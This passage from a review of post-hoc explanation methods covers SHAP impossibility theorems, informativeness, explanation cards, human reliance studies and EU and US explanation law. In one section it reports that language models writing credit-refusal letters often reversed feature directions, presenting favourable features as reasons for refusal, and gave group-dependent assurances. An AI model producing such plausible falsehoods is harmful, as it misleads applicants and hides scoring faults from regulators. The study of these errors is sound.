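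Agreement between explanations doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model either. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on inputs that may never occur in real data, so the same strange output can distort both explanations.

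## What can a reader safely infer from a faithful explanation?

Suppose a loan applicant knows the exact SHAP value of her income, +0.20, and which background data the explainer used. She probably wants to know whether a higher income would raise her score. For many kinds of model, she cannot infer this from the SHAP value, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

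### Equal SHAP values, opposite slopes

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. She has to decide between two claims about the model, for example that the score rises with income near her own income, or that it falls. She sees only the attributions, but she may use any rule to turn them into a decision. Two numbers measure how good her rule is:

- Specificity is the chance that she accepts "rises" when the score does rise.
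- Sensitivity is the chance that she rejects "rises" when the score falls.

Both numbers refer to the worst case among all the models she considers possible. If she ignores the explanation and rejects "rises" with probability *t*, her specificity is 1 − *t* and her sensitivity is *t*, so they add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, no rule based on SHAP values can do better than this kind of guessing:

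specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete (its attributions add up to the output minus the background average) and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which needs the model's gradients.

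The first assumption is that the feature can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and that some background data lie outside the range she is asking about. The second is that the possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Large enough neural networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, meet the second assumption because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

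A model with one feature is enough to show why the theorem holds. Suppose the applicant earns 50,000, and half of the background data earn 20,000 and half earn 80,000. The scores of three possible models follow straight lines between these points:

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 45,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 50,000 (applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
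| 55,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 80,000 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Background average** | **0.40** | **0.40** | **0.60** |
| **SHAP value of income** | **0.20** | **0.20** | **0** |

With only one feature, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the background average. Near 50,000 the score rises in model A and falls in model B, but the SHAP value is 0.20 in both. Any rule based only on the SHAP value must therefore reject "rises" with the same probability *t* for both models, so it is right about model B with probability *t* and about model A with probability 1 − *t*.

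Model C behaves exactly like model A near the applicant, but its SHAP value is zero. The general proof works the same way for any local behaviour and any attribution. It keeps the behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes the slopes of the lines further from the applicant until the background average produces the required attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival. They show that the values alone cannot support this conclusion, but they do not show that it was wrong.

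Limiting how fast a model's output can change does not make SHAP reliable. The theorem still holds under such a limit, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also constructs continuous models with this limit whose SHAP values are misleading.

### From worst cases to trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem occurs, so Bilodeau and colleagues also averaged over a simple family of models, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* follows a standard normal distribution. For the input *x* = 1 and certain background data, the sign of the SHAP value differed from the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of the models.

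For example, let *n* be 2, and let the background have a mean of 0 and an average square of 0.75. The SHAP value is then 0.25*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. If *a* is 2, the SHAP value is −0.5 even though the output rises with a slope of 3. A reader who takes the sign of the SHAP value as the direction of the slope will be wrong for about 31% of the models. However, a reader who knows the family and the background can work out from a SHAP value of −0.5 that *a* is 2, and so find the slope exactly.

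Their experiments used five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test inputs. To find the true local behaviour, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the model's output for 20 altered copies. They then tested whether the attributions could answer two questions:

- Would increasing the feature raise the output more than decreasing it?
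- Does the output vary more than it does in 80% of comparison cases?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and two gradient methods did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tables were simpler, so their behaviour near an input was a better guide to their behaviour farther away.

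The result for the first question is weaker evidence than it seems. The test treated any attribution above some threshold as a prediction of an increase. But in a linear model, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative value even if more income always helps. SHAP would do badly on this test even though dividing the SHAP value by that distance recovers the weight. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because published applications use it, so the experiment does show that this common reading is unreliable.

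The second question is a fairer test because features with larger weights in a linear model tend to get larger SHAP values. Near-chance results on trained networks therefore suggest a real loss of information.

### Asking the model directly

An applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help can query the model. Two queries, at incomes of 45,000 and 55,000, distinguish model A from model B. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then choosing the queries that answer it.

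They also calculated how many queries it takes to answer one such question. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a model's output by more than 1% when the pixel values change by up to 5%. Suppose also that the output can't change faster than the input. Querying random changes never raises a false alarm, and roughly 20,000 queries detect a real effect more than 90% of the time. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so the same formula gives only five for one pixel. Even 20,000 queries is not many for an explainer. KernelSHAP takes 102,200 when it is run on every subset of ten features with 100 background rows.

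Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, defend SHAP against these results. They argue that a SHAP value measures the height of a function, and that Bilodeau and colleagues tested it as if it measured the slope. They propose computing SHAP values over a range of inputs. Between 45,000 and 55,000, for example, the value rises from 0.15 to 0.25 in model A and falls from 0.25 to 0.15 in model B. Enouen and Liu prove that the resulting curves can answer any question about the model if it has no interactions. By their definition, correlated features can also create interactions.

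They suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they consider SHAP values generally trustworthy. Reproducing the predictions is the better test, because two equally accurate models can give the same applicant different predictions. Even by their argument, a single explanation is not enough, because the applicant needs the whole curve and would usually receive one value.

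### When an explanation rules something out

The reader of the SHAP value for *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x* could recover the slope because she knew what kind of model it was. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) builds this prior knowledge into a definition. Let *F* be the set of models the reader considers possible, and let *x*₀ be the input.

- *F*(predict) is the set of models in *F* that give the same output for *x*₀ as the real one.
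- *F*(explain) is the set of models in *F*(predict) for which the same explanation of *x*₀ would also be correct.

Now draw a random sample *S* of inputs. Each model produces a list of outputs on *S*. The explanation is informative if it eliminates some of these lists:

*P*( outputs possible on *S* under *F*(explain) are a strict subset of those possible under *F*(predict) ) > 0

This must hold for all samples above some size. If it holds for no sample size, the explanation is uninformative, and the reader knows no more about how the model treats other inputs than she did from the prediction.

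The definition is stricter than most notions of fidelity. An explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful but rules nothing out. The gradient of a decision tree is also faithful but rules out almost nothing. It is zero almost everywhere, so it excludes only trees with a cut exactly at the applicant's values, and moving such a cut very slightly leaves the outputs on the sample unchanged.

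For the four-score loan model, SHAP values are informative. Suppose a reader knows that the model has two yes/no features, that the four combinations are equally common in the background, and that the approved applicant's score is 0.8. The other three scores are unknown. She then learns that income has a SHAP value of 0.225 and history has 0.125. By completeness, the average score is 0.45, so the three unknown scores add up to 1.0. The gap of 0.10 between the SHAP values is half the gap between the two applicants with one feature, so their scores differ by 0.2. That leaves only one number free, but it matters:

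| High income | Clean history | Loan model | Another model with the same SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The second model approves an applicant with neither feature but would reject her if she gained just one of them. A reader who saw two positive SHAP values would not expect this. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

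### What each method needs

With continuous features and flexible models, SHAP values stop being informative altogether. Günther and colleagues prove this for decision trees of unlimited depth. The argument goes as follows:

1. Draw any finite sample of inputs, and take any tree that gives the applicant the right score. The aim is to build another tree that has the same outputs on the sample but also has the SHAP values the reader was given.
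2. The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with her.
3. With continuous features, a random input almost never shares an exact value with her.
4. So we can start from the real model and add tiny leaves around the sampled inputs, which give them whatever outputs we want. Adjusting other small leaves keeps the average the same, and the SHAP values do not change.

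The SHAP values therefore don't rule out any list of outputs. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2*ᴷ* leaves, so it can't accommodate an arbitrarily large sample this way, and SHAP values become informative again.

Similar arguments apply to the other methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope | The slope is limited and also changes at a limited rate |
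| SHAP (marginal) | Trees of unlimited depth, and sums of such trees with one tree per feature | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | Trees of unlimited depth, if the precision is below 1 | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the precision is exactly 1 |
| Counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions | The tree has a known maximum depth, or no closer input has a different outcome |

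A reader can also infer the decisions for cases close to a counterfactual if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score and the reader knows how fast the score can change. Suppose the altered applicant scores 0.65, the cut-off for approval is 0.60, and the score changes by at most 0.01 per 1,000 of income. Then incomes up to 5,000 higher or lower would also lead to approval, if nothing else changes.

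The result for gradients seems to conflict with a theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, who say that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes. But in their proof, how small the changes must be depends on the model. Under either result, a reader who doesn't know how quickly the model's gradient can change can't tell how large a change the gradient applies to.

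Günther and colleagues list LIME among the variants of the gradient and say that many of their negative results carry over to explanations derived from it. This is reasonable for LIME with a very narrow kernel. LIME's default version for tabular data samples from most of the range of the data, so the theorem about gradients does not directly cover it.

Two of the conditions in the table are hard to meet with only query access. An explainer estimates an anchor's precision from samples, so it can't establish a precision of exactly 1 unless there are few enough inputs to try them all. For the same reason, a search for counterfactuals usually can't guarantee that it has found the nearest one.

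The negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, though for anchors the proof requires that the rules not overlap. This casts doubt on the common practice of averaging many local SHAP values to describe a whole model.

### How far the theorems apply in practice

The definition of informativeness is demanding because it requires that the reader can rule something out with certainty. A counterfactual that may not be the nearest gives only another input and its outcome, as a direct query does. The theorem therefore implies that no finite number of direct queries is informative about an unrestricted model. Likewise, a model that passes a thousand ordinary tests could fail on every other input. Bilodeau and colleagues could guarantee an answer from queries only because they assumed a limit on how fast the output changes.

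If an anchor has a precision of 0.95, a reader can expect with 95% confidence that a new, randomly drawn applicant covered by the rule will get the same decision. The definition still counts the anchor as uninformative for deep trees because it demands certainty, and for any list of inputs, some tree with that precision treats all of them differently. Günther and colleagues leave an extension to such high-probability conclusions for future work.

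The positive results are weak too. SHAP values for a tree of depth *K* are guaranteed to rule anything out only when the sample has about 2*ᴷ* inputs, which is about a thousand for a depth of 10 and over a billion for a depth of 30. Every trained model is a finite program, so its complexity always has some limit, but that limit helps a reader only if it is tight and she has been told what it is.

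A simple model does not guarantee a useful attribution either. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that feature attributions can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It contrasts this with the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, which it describes as applying to complex models with many straight pieces. That description is not quite right, because their counterexamples need only a few pieces, like the lines of models A and B.

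For typical trained models, the theorems show that an explanation alone comes with no guarantee, but they do not show how often a natural reading of it is wrong. Measuring that error rate takes experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues got near-chance results for SHAP on trained networks, which are more worrying in practice than the existence of contrived trees.

### Adding a region of stability

If the reader can't assume that the model is simple, the provider can instead guarantee that the explanation is stable near the input. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if, within a stated distance of the input, it changes no faster than a stated rate. They prove that a gradient with this guarantee is informative for a class of functions where the gradient alone is not.

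*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a document for applicants. It describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and says that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She might plan to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that the higher income will not count against her, that being two years older will make no difference, and that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, but the counterfactual guarantees none of these.

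An explanation card would state which of these assumptions hold. The paper gives a complete card for an applicant in a German credit dataset who needs savings of 100 marks. The advice remains valid for any larger amount, as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing and other loans have no influence, but a change in her job or number of dependants may alter the decision.

The model behind this card is a decision tree, so the provider can read the stable region from the tree's tests. An auditor with query access can't prove that a region has no exceptions unless something limits how fast the output changes, but can sample from the region. If 1,000 random inputs from it all lead to approval, then with 95% confidence, the share of inputs in the region that would not be approved is below 0.3%. Many applicants would find this good enough, although it leaves room for exceptions that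 the card's guarantee rules out.

Von Luxburg is due to speak about this work and what it means for the European AI Act in Paris on 9 December 2026, according to the programme of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026).

### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to understand the phenomenon it predicts, such as a disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation are not enough for this. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither uses information about how the disease works, so even perfect results on both can't show that the model reaches its answer in the way the disease produces its symptoms.

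A 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined neural networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Maps of the important pixels highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that show which side of the body is which. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps were right about the networks. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers revealed the source. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

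A researcher who wanted to learn what COVID-19 looks like in an X-ray could not have told the markers from the real signs of disease by checking fidelity, because both influenced the output. Telling them apart required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for. The maps were still useful because they showed readers with that knowledge what to be suspicious of.

Testing at new hospitals exposed this shortcut, but it would not expose one that holds everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest that patients' positioning for the X-ray may be an example. If sick patients were always positioned differently from healthy ones, a model that recognized the position would make the same predictions as one that recognized the disease, just as the two loan models agree on every real applicant. To tell them apart, researchers would need an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position.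 They could create one by editing an existing image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either method requires knowledge of the disease or the ward that neither the model nor the explanation provides.

Finally, Oh and Jin consider a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. They argue that the gap remains, because two such models can have different internal structures, and only one of those structures may match the phenomenon. A scientist who has the right model will believe something true about the mechanism, but only by luck, since another scientist with equally good evidence and the other model would believe something false.

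This argument is convincing for claims about mechanisms, but it applies less well to model-agnostic explanations, which describe only inputs and outputs. If the model and the phenomenon gave the same output for every input, any correct description of how the model's output depends on its inputs would also be correct for the phenomenon. But nobody can check that they agree on every input, least of all on inputs that do not occur in the data. Changing a feature in the world may also change something the model never receives as an input.

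The philosopher Emily Sullivan takes a more favourable view in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). As *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarizes her argument, scientists can learn from a model without knowing exactly how it works inside. The main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which shows how individual preferences could divide a city into separate neighbourhoods. To claim that a real city became segregated in this way, researchers need evidence that the same process took place there.

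Oh and Jin agree that an explained model can suggest hypotheses, but say that even a hypothesis worth taking seriously needs some support from outside the model, such as an existing theory or a feasible test. The disagreement is mostly about how much credit to give the model. On either view, if a faithful explanation highlights an unfamiliar pattern in the lungs, a researcher has a reason to investigate that pattern but does not yet have a finding about COVID-19.

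## Can one model be explained differently to different people?

A lender's explanations have at least four kinds of reader: the developers who maintain the scoring model, the loan officers who use the scores, the applicants, and the regulator. A separate explainer can give each a different form of explanation, but every form leaves something out, and readers usually can't tell what is missing from theirs.

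### One set of queries, four explanations

Take the loan applicant with a high income and a poor repayment history, whose score of 0.5 falls short of the cut-off of 0.6. The explainer has made all four possible queries, so it knows the whole table of scores (0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8). If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, it could present the results like this:

| Reader | Form | Explanation | What it leaves out |
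|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chart of SHAP values | Income +0.175, history −0.125 | The cut-off and the interaction |
| Loan officer | Rule | "Refuse anyone with a poor history" | The score and the role of income |
| Applicant | Counterfactual | "With a clean history, we would have approved you" | That this works only with a high income |
| Regulator | Prose | "A high income and a clean history both raise the score, and approval requires both" | All the amounts |

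All four explanations are correct, but each could mislead its reader. The SHAP values add up to +0.05 because the applicant scores slightly above the average of 0.45, so the chart doesn't show why the lender refused her. The loan officer may assume that everyone with a clean history gets a loan. The applicant may take a lower-paid job while she repairs her record, which would leave her with a score of 0.3. The regulator learns which features count but gets no numbers to check.

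The readers also have different decisions to make. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. Loan officers mostly have to judge single predictions, while developers have to judge the whole model.

### Developers choosing and repairing a model

A developer can't read an explanation of every prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore extended LIME with a procedure called SP-LIME, which picks a few cases to look at. It explains many predictions and arranges the weights in a table *W*, with a row for each case and a column for each word. The importance of word *j* is

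*Iⱼ* = √( Σ |*Wᵢⱼ*| ),

where the sum runs over all cases *i*. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each word counts only once, so a second case with the same explanation adds nothing. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so SP-LIME adds one case at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most coverage. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

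They then ran three experiments with people. In the first, mentioned earlier, people picked the better of two classifiers more often with LIME than with a baseline method. One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting", and the other was a version trained after someone had removed many of the misleading words. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism (57.3% against 69.0%), so a developer relying on test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. The participants, 100 for each method, were crowd workers who knew a little about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They compared explanations of six posts, with up to six words in each explanation. With both LIME and the baseline, people chose correctly more often when SP-LIME selected the posts than when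 the posts were selected at random.

In the second experiment, crowd workers improved the worse classifier by marking words it should not use. Ten people each saw explanations of ten posts, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten new classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting fifty. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. After three rounds, people who saw SP-LIME's selection had removed about 200 words, compared with 157 for people who saw a random selection, and their classifiers were more accurate on the web pages.

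The third experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. It was trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognize snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

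These results show that explanations can expose a fault when readers know enough to recognize it. Most people know that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion and that snow in a photo does not distinguish a wolf from a dog. The husky experiment is weaker evidence that explanations improve judgement in general. It had no comparison group and did not include a classifier without a fault, so the students may have become more suspicious rather than better at judging classifiers.

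Professionals can also trust explanations too much. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about SHAP plots and the charts of a readable additive model. They concluded that data scientists over-trust and misuse such tools, and that few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. The crowd workers had an easier task because they only had to judge whether a word was relevant to religion, whereas using a SHAP plot correctly also requires knowing what the numbers mean.

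### Loan officers deciding when to overrule the model

A loan officer needs to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people do this. Their first two experiments used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes.

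In one study, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either prose from a language model or a heatmap made by covering parts of the image and recording how the AI's output changed.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
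| With the explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised only their confidence. A loan officer who gained confidence this way would make no better decisions and would be harder to correct.

The other experiment compared forms of support in separate groups of 20 people. Each person solved ten puzzles, and the AI answered six of them correctly. The researchers counted a recovery when a participant rejected a wrong AI answer and found the correct one. People given prose explanations recovered from 13 of 80 wrong answers (16.2%), while people given the AI's stated probability for each answer recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5%). The test across all four kinds of AI support gave *p* = .055, just above the usual significance threshold of .05.

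The two groups also saw output from different models. The prose and its predictions came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the probabilities from a network called DCNet. Some wrong answers may have been easier to spot than others. Overall accuracy was similar, at about 57% with prose and 60.5% with probabilities. Always following the AI would have given 60%.

The results were quite different for 80 people who answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance exam. This time ChatGPT-5 produced the AI answers, prose and probabilities, and again 60% of the AI answers were correct.

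| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group with the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. That group's advantage in accuracy over each of the other groups was statistically significant. The evidence on recovery is less clear. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error.

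One likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that people can check a written argument against a written question more easily than they can check a description of shapes. A loan officer is in between, because she can compare a statement about an applicant's income with the file but can't check how much weight the model gave to income.

The written explanations in these experiments gave reasons for an answer and did not have to describe how the model reached it. An explanation may therefore help people decide even if it has low fidelity, and a faithful one may not help at all. For the puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of a rule that used the AI's answer when its top probability was well above the next highest, and the person's answer otherwise. The rule reached 69.5% accuracy, higher than with any form of explanation, but they applied it only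 to existing responses.

Another recent experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), compared two kinds of written explanation, one about the system's uncertainty and one about its verdict. People found both more helpful than no explanation, but neither more helpful than the other. Participants said they used the AI explanations 55.5% of the time when the system was right and only slightly less often, 48.1%, when it was wrong.

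None of these experiments gave different explanations to people with different jobs and compared the results. They provide some evidence for matching an explanation's form to the task, but little evidence about matching it to the reader's role.

### Prose for applicants: a second translation

Few loan applicants know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means. Companies can have a language model turn the values into a letter, but the letter may misstate them, even if they describe the scoring model accurately.

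In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured these errors. They trained random forests on four datasets about credit, jobs and education, and selected 100 people from each dataset whom the model had classified unfavourably. Five language models wrote a letter of up to 250 words to each person. Their instructions included the person's data, typical values for accepted people, the predicted probability, the cut-off, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. Another language model then extracted the claims from each letter so that the researchers could compare them with the original information. In a manual check of 100 letters, it had extracted everything correctly from 94.

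For the three main features of each credit applicant, the researchers checked whether the letter gave the right direction of influence and the right order of importance. They also checked every feature value that it stated. The percentages correct were:

| Language model | Values | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
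| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

With three features per letter, an accuracy of 98% means about six wrong directions in 100 letters. At 60.5%, the average letter contains more than one wrong direction. The more expensive models made far fewer of these errors, so newer models may do better. But a lender that sends thousands of letters has a reason to choose a cheap model.

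Across all the datasets, 86% of the errors in direction presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account and having a "critical" credit history both counted in the applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described these correctly. These errors also hide problems with the scoring model. If a letter said a critical credit history had helped, a loan officer or regulator might find that odd and investigate, but the false version looks sensible and gives them no reason to.

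The SHAP values may contribute to some of these errors. For a third of the students whom the model had flagged as likely to fail, all three main features pointed towards passing. Two of the language models then described favourable features as risks. One letter told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". SHAP values explain how far a score is from the average, but the letter has to explain why the person fell on the wrong side of a cut-off. The same problem arises for the refused loan applicant with a high income, whose SHAP values add up to +0.05. A counterfactual would suit her letter better because it explains the decision relative to the cut-off.

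Errors also affected some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini reversed the effect of one to five years of experience in 37 of 39 letters. More women than men had that much experience, so only 37% of women received letters that gave the right direction for the most important feature, compared with 70% of men. Telling the model that young employees were older did not change its accuracy for them, which suggests that it was reacting to the years of experience rather than to the group. Hiding sex and age would therefore not solve this problem.

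Other differences did come from the group label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law-school applicants that race and gender had played no role, but only 12% of white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. Letters that contained this assurance mentioned fewer of the applicant's other features (10.7% instead of 23.6%). In the student data, some letters attributed the result to poor health, although the prediction model had not used health and the instructions said so. Withholding the labels removed most of these differences.

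A program can catch many of these errors because the correct values are available. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts the rank, direction and value of each feature from the draft and compares them with the SHAP table. Another component then gives the writer specific corrections. This makes the letter match the SHAP values, but it can't correct an attribution that was already misleading.

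### What the law requires

Applicants are the hardest people to explain a model to, because they usually can't query it and know little about it. But they may have the most to lose, and several laws give them a right to some kind of explanation.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, as case C-203/22. According to the court's press release of 27 February 2025, *Automated credit assessment*, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court's fuller summary adds that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either, because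 it would not be concise and intelligible, and that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court also said that, for credit profiling, a national court could accept an explanation very close to a counterfactual, one that tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

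The right to "clear and meaningful explanations" mentioned earlier is in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. In the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, the deployer, here the lender, must provide the explanation. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a system, so it could matter most where a loan officer makes the final decision and the GDPR right to information about automated decisions may not apply.

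It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and none of the exceptions mentions Article 86. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Under the amended *Article 113*, those rules apply to credit scoring and the other listed uses only from 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

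Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right comes first. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organization BEUC, treats the two rights as complementary and calls for official guidelines on how they fit together.

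The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive is more specific. Under Article 18(8), consumers can ask for human intervention when a creditor uses automated processing of personal data to assess them. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

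In the United States, Regulation B requires creditors to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The reasons must be specific, so it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require creditors to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a creditor could give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short.

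The commentary also describes two ways to choose which reasons to give when a lender uses a credit-scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. A black-box model with interactions doesn't give each factor separate points, so the lender needs an attribution method to assign them, and the two comparison groups become two choices of background data for that method. The group that only just passed is close to the reference that Shanklin and colleagues recommend.

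### How far post-hoc explanations meet these duties

Feature attributions fit the US rule fairly well. For the loan applicant with neither a high income nor a clean history, SHAP values measured from the average are −0.175 for income and −0.075 for history, so the notice would list both, with income first. The notice would not include the fact that with a higher income alone she would score 0.5 and be refused again, but Regulation B does not require this.

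The EU duties are harder to meet because the explanation must describe what the company "actually applied". LIME's equally weighted line gives the applicant with a high income and a poor history a score of 0.55, but the lender's model gave her 0.5. SHAP values divide up the real score, although the model never calculates those amounts. The Court did not rule on feature attributions, so they might be acceptable as a description of how the company used each item of data, provided they are faithful and the company states what it compared the applicant with.

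Counterfactuals have a stronger case. One query can confirm that the model would have given this applicant 0.8 with a clean history. That statement is short, the applicant can understand it without knowing what an attribution is, and the lender can make it without disclosing the model. It directly answers an applicant who wants to know what to change, as long as the change is possible and the lender keeps the same model.

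However, a counterfactual may not show all the data the company used. This applicant's counterfactual does not mention income, although her high income raised her score from 0.2 to 0.5. A lender could solve this by reporting several variations, including some that make the outcome worse. For the loan model, three variations would complete the table. With thirty features, the lender would have to choose which variations to report, and the applicant would have to trust that choice.

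In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider this problem fundamental. They argue that the person giving an explanation often has interests opposed to those of the person receiving it. For example, a lender wants to defend a decision that the applicant may want to challenge. Because post-hoc methods leave so many choices open, the lender can select whichever explanation suits it.

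The loan model shows how easy this is. The applicant with neither feature has a score of 0.2. The SHAP values depend on which single reference applicant the lender compares her with:

| Reference applicant | Income | History |
|---|---|---|
| High income, poor history (0.5) | −0.3 | 0 |
| Low income, clean history (0.3) | 0 | −0.1 |
| High income, clean history (0.8) | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Every row is an exact calculation, but the lender could use the first row to blame only her income and the second to blame only her history. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the law's transparency objectives. This seems too broad for counterfactuals, since the lender can choose among true statements but risks discovery if it makes a false one. Their conclusion is still a strong argument against letting the lender choose the reference. A rule that fixed the reference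 would remove much of the lender's freedom, and the US commentary partly provides such a rule.

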